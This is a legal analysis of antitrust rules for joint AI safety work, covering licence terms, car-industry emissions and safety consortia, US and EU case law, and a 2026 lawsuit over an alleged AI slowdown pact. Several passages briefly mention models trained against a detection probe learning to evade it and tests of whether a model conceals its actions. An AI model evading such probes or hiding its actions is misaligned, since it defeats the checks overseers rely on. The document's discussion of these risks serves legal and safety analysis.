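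AI training methods are harder to control than amplifiers, because developers protect them mainly by keeping them secret. A patent can be enforced even against someone who invents the same thing independently, but the owner has to publish the invention. The owner would also have trouble detecting a rival's use of it in a private training run. A licence of secret know-how binds the company that signed it, but gives little protection once the secret is out.

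In their 2017 licensing guidelines, the Justice Department and the FTC view field-of-use limits favourably. An owner may be more willing to license a technology if it can keep some fields for itself, and a licensee may invest more in a field where it has protection. The agencies worry mainly about licences that restrain competition that would otherwise have existed. They ordinarily do not challenge a licence if it contains no plainly anticompetitive term and the parties have no more than 20% of each affected market. The agencies kept this guidance when they withdrew their collaboration guidelines.

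*Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* replaced the EU's 2014 technology transfer regulation on 1 May 2026 and will expire on 30 April 2038. It exempts certain licences between two companies for making goods or services, but does not apply to licences within a research agreement that the 2023 research regulation covers. A and B would therefore need it mainly for technology they license separately, such as fact-checking software that A already had.

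The new regulation sets a combined market share limit of 20% for competitors. A technology that has not yet led to any sales counts as having no share of the technology market. That doesn't help A and B much, because their 30% share of the product market still counts.

Field-of-use terms between competitors are not hardcore restrictions under these rules, but they can easily turn into an agreement to divide the market. Suppose A licenses its probe for detecting false statements to B for legal products, and B licenses its method for correcting them to A for medical products. This may be acceptable if both remain free to use their own technology in any field. It becomes market allocation if the companies make the licences exclusive, so that each leaves the other's field, or if they also restrict how each uses its own technology. The European Commission would treat it as a warning sign if B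 dropped its own medical products without a business reason.

American courts can reach the same conclusion. In *Hartford-Empire* (1945), the Supreme Court found that companies had broken antitrust law by pooling their glassmaking patents and dividing the industry by type of glassware, even though each could cite a patent licence.

The Commission is less worried when both partners may use each other's technology in the same fields, because such terms seldom remove existing competition. The Commission also prefers fields defined by the technical characteristics of the product. "Safety" fits this badly because it describes a purpose. "A separate program that checks answers before users see them" fits better because an engineer can tell whether the company has stayed within it.

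### An outline licence

The table sets out a licence that A and B might draft if they wanted to confine their method to safety uses.

| Term | Outline |
|---|---|
| Existing technology | Each company keeps what it brought to the project. It licenses to the other only the items on a dated list that the method cannot work without. |
| New technology | Both companies own the joint code, test results and trained probes. Each may use them for any research. |
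| Permitted field | In products, each may use them only in programs separate from the main model that detect or flag false statements. |
| Improvements | Each company owns its own improvements and need not share them. It must report any serious safety fault in the method. |
| Audit | Once a year an independent engineer inspects code and training logs, and reports only whether the company has stayed within the permitted field. |
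| Exit | Either company may leave on 90 days' notice. It keeps the results that exist by then, deletes the other's confidential files and receives nothing further. The field restriction ends two years later. |

The list of existing technology prevents arguments about who owned what, but if B's engineers study A's fact-checking software, they will still learn how to build something similar. The European Commission accepts that know-how is very difficult or impossible to recover once disclosed. A could protect the design by running the software itself and sending B only the verdicts, but A would then see what B's unreleased model writes.

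The licence's term on new technology allows any research because EU law more or less requires it. This leaves a large gap. B can train a new model with the method as an experiment, like the result and then want to sell it. The licence forbids the sale, but the method has already changed the model's parameters, and B cannot simply remove that effect. It could go back to a copy saved before that stage and repeat all the later training, at great expense. If B had also trained a smaller model on the new model's answers, it would have to deal with that model too.

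The licence's permitted field works well for a separate checking program, which B can switch off at any time. But B can also use the checker's verdicts as a reward for training its main model. Some of the project's lessons, such as Prasad and colleagues' technique of leaving corrections in the text as the model writes, are simple enough to state in one sentence, and a licence cannot make an engineer forget them.

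Software companies often deal with this problem through a "residuals" clause, which lets staff use whatever they remember without notes. Here, such a clause would remove most of the restriction. Without one, an engineer who moved to a product team could breach the licence just by using what they remembered. A and B could compromise by restricting only code, data and trained probes, not ideas.

They could also place limited restrictions on what particular employees do. The Commission allows a licence to bar people trained in secret know-how from research with other companies, if this is necessary to protect the secret. That stops the method from leaking to a third developer but doesn't stop B from using the method in its own product. A permanent ban on moving those people to B's product teams would begin to look like a restriction on B's independent research.

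The licence does not require A and B to share improvements, because sharing all of them could prevent either company from gaining a lead. The Commission warns about this risk in licences between competitors. It also refuses to exempt terms that require a licensee to hand over exclusive rights to its improvements. The licence does include a much narrower duty to report safety faults. For example, A would have to tell B if models trained with the method began to produce invented claims that the probe missed.

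An auditor could find copied files and unexplained rewards in the training logs, but would probably miss a method that B had rewritten from memory. The auditor shouldn't work for A, because training logs reveal a lot about unreleased models. The European Commission accepts exchanges of sensitive information in a lawful research project only as far as the project needs them, and a yes-or-no report from an outside auditor is easier to defend under that standard. The July bill's "reasonable internal controls" would be cheaper, but each company would be checking its own compliance.

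The terms for ending a collaboration are the hardest to enforce, because a developer that deletes its partner's files still keeps what it has learned. Regulators have sometimes made companies delete whole models. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete face-recognition models built from users' photos without proper consent. No frontier developer is likely to sign a contract that could force it to delete its main product, so the realistic remedy is financial compensation.

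The European Commission treats it as a hardcore restriction to make a licensee pay royalties on products made solely with the licensee's own technology. Charging B a share of all its revenue could therefore be a hardcore restriction if some of its products didn't use the joint method. A fixed fee for use outside the permitted field would be safer, but it has to be low enough that B can afford to keep developing its own methods.

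The licence can control code, data and separate tools reasonably well for a year or two, but not ideas, and it has little practical effect on a model after training. A and B could use it for a checking program, but it would be a poor way to keep a training method out of their products.

### What A and B may do with their method

A and B don't have to restrict the method. The table compares the main options, assuming several other developers are also trying to reduce false statements.

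| Agreement | What customers get | Likely competition problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone how to use the method | Two more truthful models | Small, if other methods remain in development |
| Both use it only in a separate checker | Warnings about false statements, but no better main model | Uncertain, because the limit holds back both main products |
| A uses it in medical products and B in legal ones | One improved supplier in each field | Serious, because the companies have divided customers |
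| Both wait until both are ready | The same improvement, later | Serious, because neither can gain by being first |
| Neither uses it in any product | Nothing | Serious, because both give up a better product |

A ban on using the method in products would itself restrain competition. Customers choose models partly by their error rates, and under the ban neither company could use the method to compete for those customers. Competition law does not require rivals to keep joint research out of their products, and an agreement between them to stop improving those products is a greater concern under that law. A lawyer might still propose the ban to show that the project was only about safety.

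The European Commission says that companies may break the law by using a research agreement to delay a product or to "limit the improvement of a jointly developed product or technology". It has punished car makers for limiting how far they would use a technology they had developed together. It can also withdraw the research exemption if partners, without good reason, fail to exploit their results. Gavin advises companies to record their reasons for not exploiting results, but A and B would have trouble giving a good reason.

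An American court would probably ask whether the project needed the ban. A might argue that it would never have shared its fact-checking technology if B could then use it to compete. That is a reasonable argument for limiting B's use of A's existing technology. It is much weaker for a method that both companies built, and weaker still if A has also promised not to use that method.

The best argument for a ban is that product use might be dangerous, because a model trained against a probe may learn to evade it. Users would then trust the model more than they should. The European Commission accepts in its licensing rules that even a hardcore restriction may be lawful in exceptional cases, if a product is dangerous and the restriction is objectively necessary for safety or health. It would want evidence independent of the companies' own opinions. Test results showing that trained models had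 learned to evade the probe might be enough.

But those results would usually justify sharing the warning, not agreeing to a ban. Once A and B know about the fault, each can decide on its own to wait. They would need a joint promise only if each feared that the other would go ahead anyway. That promise would be an agreement on the pace of product development, and they would have to defend it as one.

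The ban would also defeat the purpose of the project. False statements do harm when people rely on them, and most of those people are using a product, so A and B would protect almost nobody if they kept the method out of their products.

For this method, then, A and B would do best to share the research and leave each other free to use it. Two models trained in the same way may make the same mistakes, though, and each developer would have less reason to look for something better. A and B can reduce these risks by keeping the joint project narrow and continuing their own work on other methods. They should also avoid telling each other which models will use the method or when those models will go on sale. Otherwise they could end up coordinating their releases without having agreed to a ban.

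## Car industry research consortia and the cases against car makers

Car makers have worked together on pollution and safety since the 1950s while competing for the same buyers. Some results, such as automatic braking, also help to sell cars, so these projects raise much the same problem as A and B's method for reducing false statements. They have a longer legal history. The Justice Department in 1969 and the European Commission in 2021 accused car makers of using joint work on exhaust cleaning to avoid competing on it. Between those cases, American companies set up two research bodies that have run for about three decades without a known antitrust challenge.

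### The American smog case

In the early 1950s researchers discovered that cars caused much of America's smog. The American manufacturers responded in 1955 with a cross-licence, which let each company use the others' patents on pollution controls without paying royalties. They also agreed to exchange all their technical data on the licensed devices through a committee of their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. Judge Real (1973), in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, saw nothing illegal in the cross-licence itself. But through the same committee the companies agreed not to publish development data, or offer a finished device to the public, unless all consented, so any one company could block another's product.

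The dispute centred on a "blow-by" device that General Motors had developed. Some unburned fuel leaks past an engine's pistons into the crankcase below. Older cars released it into the air, while the device feeds it back into the engine. The device cost the buyer $5 to $10, according to TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, and all cars had it from the 1963 models onward. The Justice Department alleged that the companies could have fitted it a year earlier but agreed to wait.

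Fifteen states later sued as well. Their complaint, the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), alleges that the companies made this agreement in 1961 for cars sold outside California, although at least some of them had been willing to fit the device for 1962. It also alleges that they agreed in late 1962 and 1963 to delay an improved version, which California's pollution board had indicated it would require.

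The companies also allegedly agreed to appraise outside inventors' patents jointly, and to insist that if one of them obtained a licence, the others could have one on equally good terms. This would have stopped an inventor with a better device from getting manufacturers to compete for it. The Justice Department claimed that executives had called new exhaust controls for the 1966 models "technologically impossible", and that the companies fitted them only because firms outside the industry had developed similar ones.

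The Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors on 10 January 1969. It charged them under Section 1 with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies denied the charge. Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution, which the federal government had encouraged.

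No court decided whether the delays happened as alleged. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California wrote in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) that a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment. After eight months of negotiation, the two sides settled through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. The companies refused to admit liability. An admission would have helped others sue them for treble damages.

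The State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) reprints the decree of October 1969. It forbade the companies to conspire to limit the development, manufacture, installation or sale of pollution controls. More specifically, they could not agree with one another to:

- delay installing a device, or restrict each company's own choice of date
- exchange confidential information about applied research, product development or manufacturing
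- restrict publicity about their research
- cross-license patents that they had yet to obtain
- appraise outsiders' patents jointly, or demand terms as good as any rival's
- withhold individual statements from regulators
- file most kinds of joint statement with regulators without permission, above all on whether or when they could meet a standard

The companies also had to leave the 1955 agreement and license existing patents under it to anyone royalty-free. Despite the ban on exchanging information, they could still discuss basic research into the causes and effects of pollution and ways of testing devices, and could exchange test data from advanced prototypes for testing purposes. A similar rule for AI would let developers discuss why models deceive people and how to measure deception, but not how each company trains its own model to stop deceiving people.

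A list of the committee's reports, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), suggests why the government wanted the information ban. Many of the reports concern measurement, such as whether different laboratories got the same readings. But on 17 December 1968, less than four weeks before the Justice Department sued, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and International Harvester each presented pollution controls intended for their 1970 vehicles. The committee had begun with the causes of smog, but rivals were now using it to describe their next products to each other.

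The decree stopped the conduct but did nothing about cars already on the road. States and cities wanted the companies to pay for fitting pollution controls to those cars. Judge Real assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay installing controls, but he still dismissed 34 suits. He reasoned that antitrust law exists to protect competition, and that the smog came from cars the companies had sold in competition with one another. An appeals court had already rejected the plaintiffs' claims for damages.

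The government's first attempt to relax the decree failed when Judge Curtis (1981), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, set aside the change because the Justice Department had not followed the required procedure, which included explaining the change and inviting public comment. A year later the court approved a revised decree that dropped the ban on exchanging information and expressly allowed lawful joint research and development. For another five years, the revised decree kept the ban on agreeing to delay installation.

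### USCAR and the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership

Chrysler, Ford and General Motors founded the United States Council for Automotive Research (USCAR) in 1992, five years after the revised decree expired. By then Congress had passed its 1984 law protecting joint research. USCAR coordinates projects on batteries, materials, emissions and safety that its members consider pre-competitive, meaning they can share the results before each designs its own product.

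USCAR's battery consortium, which the three companies had started a year earlier, shares costs with the Department of Energy. It sets targets for cost and performance, publishes test procedures and pays outside suppliers to develop batteries that meet the targets. Each car maker then chooses its own supplier and designs its own vehicles. USCAR's safety researchers helped develop crash-test dummies, including one that represents a small woman in a side collision. Customers don't buy the dummies, but better ones help every manufacturer test whether its cars protect people.

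USCAR's most ambitious project, the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles, was closer to a product. The Clinton administration and the three companies began it in 1993 to develop a family car that could travel 80 miles on a gallon of fuel. Government laboratories and the companies shared research on engines, batteries and lightweight materials, but in 2000 each company showed its own concept car (the GM Precept, the Ford Prodigy and the Dodge ESX3).

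Ford and General Motors formed the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (CAMP) in 1995 to speed up the introduction of systems that help drivers avoid collisions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, paid for much of its work and published the reports. Other manufacturers joined particular projects, including one on radio messages between cars.

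One of CAMP's first projects was on forward collision warnings, which alert a driver who is about to hit the car in front. The warning has to come early enough for the driver to brake, but drivers ignore or switch off a system that warns them too often. To find the right moment, the researchers needed people to brake dangerously late without hurting anyone. They built a dummy rear end of a car and towed it behind a real car on a collapsible beam. Volunteers drove towards it on a test track and braked at the last moment they thought possible. The researchers used these trials to work out when a warning should sound, and wrote tests that any manufacturer could run on a finished car. NHTSA published the results in 1999.

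The project left open how a car should detect the vehicle ahead. In 2009 Ford introduced a system that used radar and prepared the brakes for a hard stop. Two years later General Motors introduced one that used a camera. From the 2011 model year, NHTSA told buyers which cars had a forward collision warning that passed its own tests. In one test, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 45 miles per hour and must warn the driver at least 2.1 seconds before impact. The companies could compete on price, false alarms and how much earlier than the minimum their warnings came.

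In 2016, 20 car makers promised NHTSA and an insurers' research institute that automatic emergency braking would be standard on nearly all their new cars by September 2022. This looks riskier than the step before it because it involved a date, and in the smog case the Justice Department had objected to an alleged agreement on when to install a safety device. But the 2016 promise was public and set only a latest date. About half of the companies had met it by 2020.

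### The European diesel case

The German manufacturers also had good reasons to cooperate. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Selective catalytic reduction removes much of this pollution by injecting AdBlue, a solution of urea and water, into the exhaust. Drivers have to refill a separate tank with AdBlue, so manufacturers needed a common fluid and places where drivers could buy it.

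Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about these systems. They coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, and exchanged figures for assumed average consumption. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter to the companies, dates this conduct from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014.

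Tank size matters because, in general, removing more nitrogen oxide takes more AdBlue:

average AdBlue use = tank size / distance between refills

Suppose a car has a 16-litre AdBlue tank and uses one litre every 1,000 kilometres, so it needs a refill every 16,000 kilometres. If the engineers double the dose to clean the exhaust better, the car needs either a 32-litre tank or a refill every 8,000 kilometres. A bigger tank adds weight and takes up space, and drivers dislike frequent refills. Companies that agree on both tank size and refill distance have therefore more or less agreed on how much AdBlue their cars will use, and each can stop worrying that a competitor will sell a cleaner car.

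The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875,189,000 in July 2021, according to the IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021). Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021) gives Volkswagen's share as €502,362,000 and BMW's as €372,827,000. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three companies admitted taking part and settled. The case was separate from the scandal over Volkswagen's use of software to cheat in emissions tests.

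The Commission did not need to show that the companies had fixed prices, because Article 101 also forbids agreements to limit technical development. It treated this agreement as a restriction "by object", meaning one harmful enough by its nature that the Commission need not prove its effects. The companies' own documents described AdBlue refilling as relevant to customers, according to Portolano's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*.

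BMW had a reasonable point about the agreement's effects. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* says that its tanks were always well above the agreed sizes, that most of its vehicles had two of them, and that the Commission recognised this. But a company can break the by-object rule without carrying out the agreement, as Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains, so the fines don't measure how much dirtier the cars were.

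This was the first time the Commission had fined companies solely for restricting technical development, and it reduced the fines by 20% because the theory was new. The companies' admissions meant that no court tested the theory in this case. CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations* reports that the Commission also investigated their cooperation on particle filters for petrol cars, but dropped that charge for lack of evidence.

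The Commission's letter also lists eight parts of the cooperation that its competition department saw no reason to pursue.

| Joint work | Main reason for not pursuing it |
|---|---|
| Software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company adjusted it separately for each of its car models |
| Concentrating joint development on systems that use liquid AdBlue | Each remained free to develop and sell other technologies |
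| Standard filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump |
| Specifications for parts | They set minimum quality, and each company could ask for more |
| Quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could make one fluid for every car |
| Warnings to refill the tank | Customers did not seem to choose cars by them, and a common system helped people who changed cars |
| Planning places to buy AdBlue | Drivers needed them, provided that the companies shared demand figures only in anonymous, combined form |
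| A common position on future emissions laws | It concerned only legislation |

The letter gives the department's view, not a formal decision, but it is unusually useful to a lawyer because it covers both lawful and unlawful work by the same engineers on the same device.

### What separated the lawful work from the unlawful

The companies could develop the dosing software and the filler neck jointly because each remained free to build a car that cleaned its exhaust better than the others did. The tank agreement made it less likely that any of them would. The distinction between research and products does not explain the Commission's list, because both the software and the filler neck went into cars that people bought.

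Minimum standards and upper limits therefore need different treatment, even if they use the same number. If the car makers had agreed that every tank must hold at least 16 litres, a company that wanted a cleaner car could still have fitted a 30-litre one. Similarly, two AI developers could agree that their jailbreak classifiers should block at least 95% of a set of attacks. They would be in legal trouble if they also agreed not to exceed 95% because stricter filters are slower and annoy customers. Such a limit would make both products less safe, and a joint safety team could easily agree to it while discussing what was practical.

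The kind of information that companies exchanged also mattered. Combined figures for AdBlue demand helped fuel suppliers without revealing any one car maker's plans, whereas each company's expected consumption showed its rivals roughly how far it intended to clean its exhaust. The smog committee's presentations on 1970 vehicles likewise revealed individual companies' plans. CAMP's reports on how late people brake revealed almost nothing about the sensors that Ford or General Motors would choose.

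CAMP published its test methods and left product decisions to each company, whereas the smog committee's members could stop one another from publishing or selling. Government involvement is a weaker distinction, because although NHTSA funded CAMP, the federal government had also encouraged the cooperation that it attacked in 1969.

The enforcers in both cases wanted more competition to improve the blow-by device and the AdBlue systems, which were useful technologies. They did not object that joint research had improved the companies' products. Enforcers who took the same view of AI would not object to a capability spillover in itself.

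The German case is also an example of scope drift, the gradual spread of a collaboration beyond its stated purpose. Engineers who have agreed on a filler neck, a fluid and a refill warning will naturally next ask how large the tank should be. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called the German case one of "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong", Daily Sabah reported.

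### How far the comparison holds for AI

The comparison works best for AI projects that measure something. A shared test of whether a model conceals its actions resembles CAMP's test track, as long as each company decides how to pass it. However, AI developers can use an automatically graded hacking task to train a model to hack better, whereas running NHTSA's warning test doesn't improve a car's radar. AI developers would have to keep a shared test away from their training teams to get the separation between testing and development that car makers get automatically.

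Training methods are harder still. The closest car equivalent is the dosing software, a common platform that each company adjusted for its own cars. Rival AI developers could likewise share the code for RLHF and train with their own preference data. However, a better dosing program improves only one part of a car, while a better training method may improve a model's writing, programming and refusals at once, so the partners would have fewer separate features to compete on.

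The EU's Euro 6 standard also sets a binding limit for diesel cars of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the official test. The Commission could therefore say precisely that the companies had avoided competing to clean emissions beyond the legal requirement. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it sets no comparable limit on how often a jailbreak may succeed. If the leading developers set that limit themselves, customers and regulators might treat it as the normal level of safety, and the companies might have little reason to do better.

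The lack of limits also gives AI developers a better argument for cooperating than car makers have. Car makers cannot legally sell cars that exceed the emissions limit, so they don't need an agreement to stop competitors from undercutting them by ignoring it. An AI developer that spends heavily on safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't, so developers could reasonably want a common minimum. However, a regulator could set that minimum without an agreement among competitors.

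The car cases are least relevant to a joint pause in AI development. Both concerned companies that had allegedly held back a safety improvement, so more competition would probably have meant cleaner air. Developers who agreed to pause would be holding back capabilities because they thought them dangerous, and more competition might bring those capabilities sooner. A court could use the smog decree as a precedent against agreeing on installation dates, but the decree did not address a device that was safer to install late.

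## What enforcers and courts would treat as crossing the line

Courts look first at what rivals agreed to do and only later, if at all, at why. A joint AI safety project can therefore break antitrust law even if everyone in it is sincere about safety. The table sorts four kinds of conduct from least to most risky under American law.

| Conduct | Likely rule | What a plaintiff would have to prove |
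|---|---|---|
| Jointly developing product features under a safety label | Rule of reason | Harm to competition in some market, for example because few other developers are working on the same thing |
| Exchanging release dates or training plans | Rule of reason for the exchange itself | That the companies exchanged current, specific and private plans, and that this probably weakened competition |
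| Agreeing not to research or deploy something | Per se rule, unless a real joint project needs the promise | The agreement and, if a project does need the promise, harm to competition |
| Agreeing to delay a model | Per se rule, or a shortened rule of reason | The agreement, and that it limits what the companies sell |

Joint development is the safest of the four because it usually benefits customers. Suppose A and B together build a better long-term memory for their assistants and call it safety research, because an assistant that remembers a user's allergies is less likely to cause harm. A court would ask how many other developers were building similar features, just as it would without the label. But a judge who found the label unconvincing might be less willing to believe the companies' other claims.

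Exchanged launch dates are often most damaging as evidence of a more serious violation. If two companies swap dates and then both launch later than planned, they appear to have agreed to delay. European law is stricter about the exchange itself. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting about future plans can be enough to infringe competition law. The court also presumes that companies that stay in the market use what they heard.

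A promise not to research something may be lawful if it is "ancillary", meaning reasonably necessary to a legitimate project. For example, one developer might refuse to share confidential data unless the other agreed not to use it in a rival project. An agreement to delay releasing a model is harder to defend as ancillary, since research seldom requires developers to stop selling products.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output per se. The Court used the rule of reason in that case, however, because college football teams have to agree on some things to play at all, but it still struck down the NCAA's limits on televised games. Courts also hesitate to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar kinds of agreement, and a pause in AI development would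 be new. They might instead take a "quick look", in which they presume harm because the nature of the agreement makes it obvious, and require the companies to justify the agreement.

### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association forbade its members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners, making buildings and bridges dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument without deciding whether it was true, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that courts applying the rule of reason consider only how an agreement affects competition, and that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public.

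The Court pointed out that badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people. If every dangerous product were exempt, little of the Act would be left. An industry that thinks competition is too dangerous should make that argument to Congress.

In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists agreed among themselves not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, who wanted to see them before paying for treatment. The dentists had a narrower excuse, that insurers who relied on X-rays alone might refuse to pay for treatment patients needed. The Court applied the rule of reason but did not require a detailed market study, because the dentists had plainly agreed to withhold something their customers wanted, and in some places insurers had been unable to get it.

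The Court rejected the dentists' excuse for two reasons. First, the dentists were in effect arguing that customers with more information would make dangerous choices, an argument the Court had already rejected in the engineers' case. Second, nobody had shown that insurers' use of X-rays led to worse care, and insurers employed dentists to review doubtful claims. So even a court willing to listen to a safety argument would want proof that the danger was real and that the agreement reduced it.

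AI developers could reply that an accident might hurt millions of people who never bought a model. Felstead thinks a court might treat some pauses more charitably for this reason. But the engineers could have made a similar argument, because most of the people on a collapsing bridge did not hire the engineer. The difference is mainly in scale. It is very large and may well persuade Congress, but the 1978 reasoning makes no exception for large dangers.

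European courts have allowed more room for public-interest arguments. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants to protect lawyers' independence. In 2023 it ruled that this reasoning cannot justify restrictions "by object", the category the European Commission applied to the car makers' AdBlue agreement. A joint limit on AI development would probably fall into the same category. The companies would then have to meet the conditions for an individual exemption, which include giving consumers a fair share of the benefit.

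### Research ventures and standards

Joint safety research is not suspect in itself. The engineers lost because they had agreed not to compete on price, but they remained free to write design standards and study bridge failures. Most of what frontier developers do together is closer to writing standards and studying failures.

Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, would go further and presume such work lawful. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, asks the agencies to say that they will ordinarily not challenge a research venture that meets four conditions:

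- It does research or other work that comes before commercial sale.
- Any restrictions on the partners are reasonably necessary to the project.
- The partners remain free to compete with the products they make afterwards.
- Firewalls keep out sensitive information that the project doesn't need.

He would protect shared red-teaming methods, incident reports and safety tests in the same way. Protection would end if the partners made a bare agreement on price or output, accepted restrictions unrelated to the project, or kept rivals out without a technical or investment reason. He worries mainly that companies will abandon useful projects out of fear, the same worry Felstead has about investigations.

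The first condition is a poor fit for AI, because a training method can go from research into a product in weeks. The third condition is a better guide, and A and B's method for reducing false statements would meet it as long as each company could decide for itself how to use the result.

Standards get similar treatment, provided nobody forces them on the market. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a gas industry association tested heaters for safety and gave its seal to those that passed. A manufacturer whose heater failed sued, claiming that the tests were not objective and that gas companies refused to supply gas to heaters without the seal. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. In *Consolidated Metal Products* (1988), an oil industry body was slow to certify a new part for wells, but a federal appeals court found no violation because buyers could still purchase the part without the certificate.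 An AI testing body that publishes results would resemble the oil body, but it would look much more like the gas association if the leading cloud companies agreed not to host any model that failed.

Courts may also examine a restriction more fully when it could plausibly help customers. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court thought that limits on dentists' advertising might protect patients who couldn't judge the claims. Developers could cite this case to defend a common rule on how they advertise safety scores, but it would help them less in defending an agreement to withhold the model itself.

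### Proving pretext and scope drift

A pretext is a stated justification that is not the real reason for an agreement. Pretext matters under the rule of reason, where the companies can offer a justification, and would matter even more under the July bill's "exclusive purpose" test. A plaintiff in a per se case doesn't need to prove it, because an honest motive would be no defence.

The companies write the agendas, often with a lawyer's help, so a plaintiff will compare them with the minutes, and both with private notes and messages. An agenda may list "jailbreak results" while an engineer's notebook records that B will launch in April. If the minutes of a four-hour meeting cover only 20 minutes of conversation, lawyers can question attendees under oath about the rest.

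The attendance list can be as revealing. Safety researchers would be expected at a meeting about jailbreaks, but the presence of the person who sets launch dates would need an explanation. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote a fire-safety code and vote against a proposal to approve plastic pipe. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote at the annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers said that plastic pipe was a fire hazard, and some of them may have believed it, but packing the meeting did not test that claim. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable.

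Training logs and code repositories can show that results went to product teams. Sharing results this way isn't necessarily unlawful, but evidence of it would be awkward for companies that had told a court or an agency that the project was kept separate from products.

Parallel changes in release plans are harder to interpret. Two developers may both postpone a launch because they have found the same security hole or cannot get enough chips. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just parallel conduct. Internal plans from before and after a meeting are therefore important, especially if a company held back a finished model despite strong commercial reasons to release it.

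A restriction that covers much more than the stated risk is also good evidence, because the companies can't easily blame it on a careless employee. PolyGram and Warner had each sold an album by the Three Tenors and agreed to distribute a new one together in 1998. They later agreed not to discount or advertise the two older albums while the new one was being released. After their lawyers objected, the companies exchanged letters disowning the agreement but largely kept to it. In 2005 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that they had broken the law. The joint album was legitimate, but it did not justify restrictions on albums outside the venture.

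### A project that drifts over 18 months

Suppose A and B start a joint project on hacking tests.

| Month | What happens | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They agree to build the tests together. Each will run them on its own models and decide alone what to do about the results. | Rule of reason, low risk |
| 5 | The engineers find a training method that makes models refuse more attacks. It also improves programming, and both product teams adopt it. | Rule of reason, but the companies are now developing products together |
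| 9 | To plan the next tests, A mentions that its new model will be ready in March. B replies that its own is due in April. | First serious problem: an exchange of release dates |
| 12 | Product managers join the meetings. Both companies promise not to release a model that scores above 60% until both have stronger safeguards. | Probable breach: an agreement to delay |
| 14 | Each company moves its launch to June. | Evidence of the agreement, and a basis for damages |
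| 18 | They extend the promise to voice assistants that can't write code. | The safety explanation no longer fits |

The capability spillover in month 5 is A and B's least serious problem, because two better products are usually good for customers, although the companies should check how many other developers are still competing. They may also have lost some legal protection, because the National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages only for work that the partners have described to the agencies. If A and B described a testing project, they would need to file again to cover the training method.

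The exchange in month 9 probably seemed harmless to the engineers, who only wanted to book time on the computers. They could have avoided it by letting each company run the tests whenever its model was ready.

The legal position changes most in month 12, when the two companies promise each other to delay launching. Before then, an American plaintiff would have to show harm to competition in some market. Afterwards, proving that they made the promise might be enough. The companies would have broken the law even if they both went back on the promise and launched in the spring, though nobody could then claim damages for a delay. Company A could lawfully have looked at its own score and decided alone to wait.

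By month 18 the companies would struggle to explain the promise even to a sympathetic judge. B could limit its liability by withdrawing, though it would still be liable for the earlier period. It would have to make the withdrawal clear, for example by telling A that it no longer accepts the promise. Quietly missing a few meetings might not be enough.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. The alleged agreement has not been proven.

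*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the complaint, which alleges that the four companies breached Section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs ask for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. Their evidence consists of press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and they allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

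The alleged proposal was Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called for slower development. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he thought the government should mediate discussions between developers "or at least enable" them. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported him that day, which the plaintiffs treat as acceptance.

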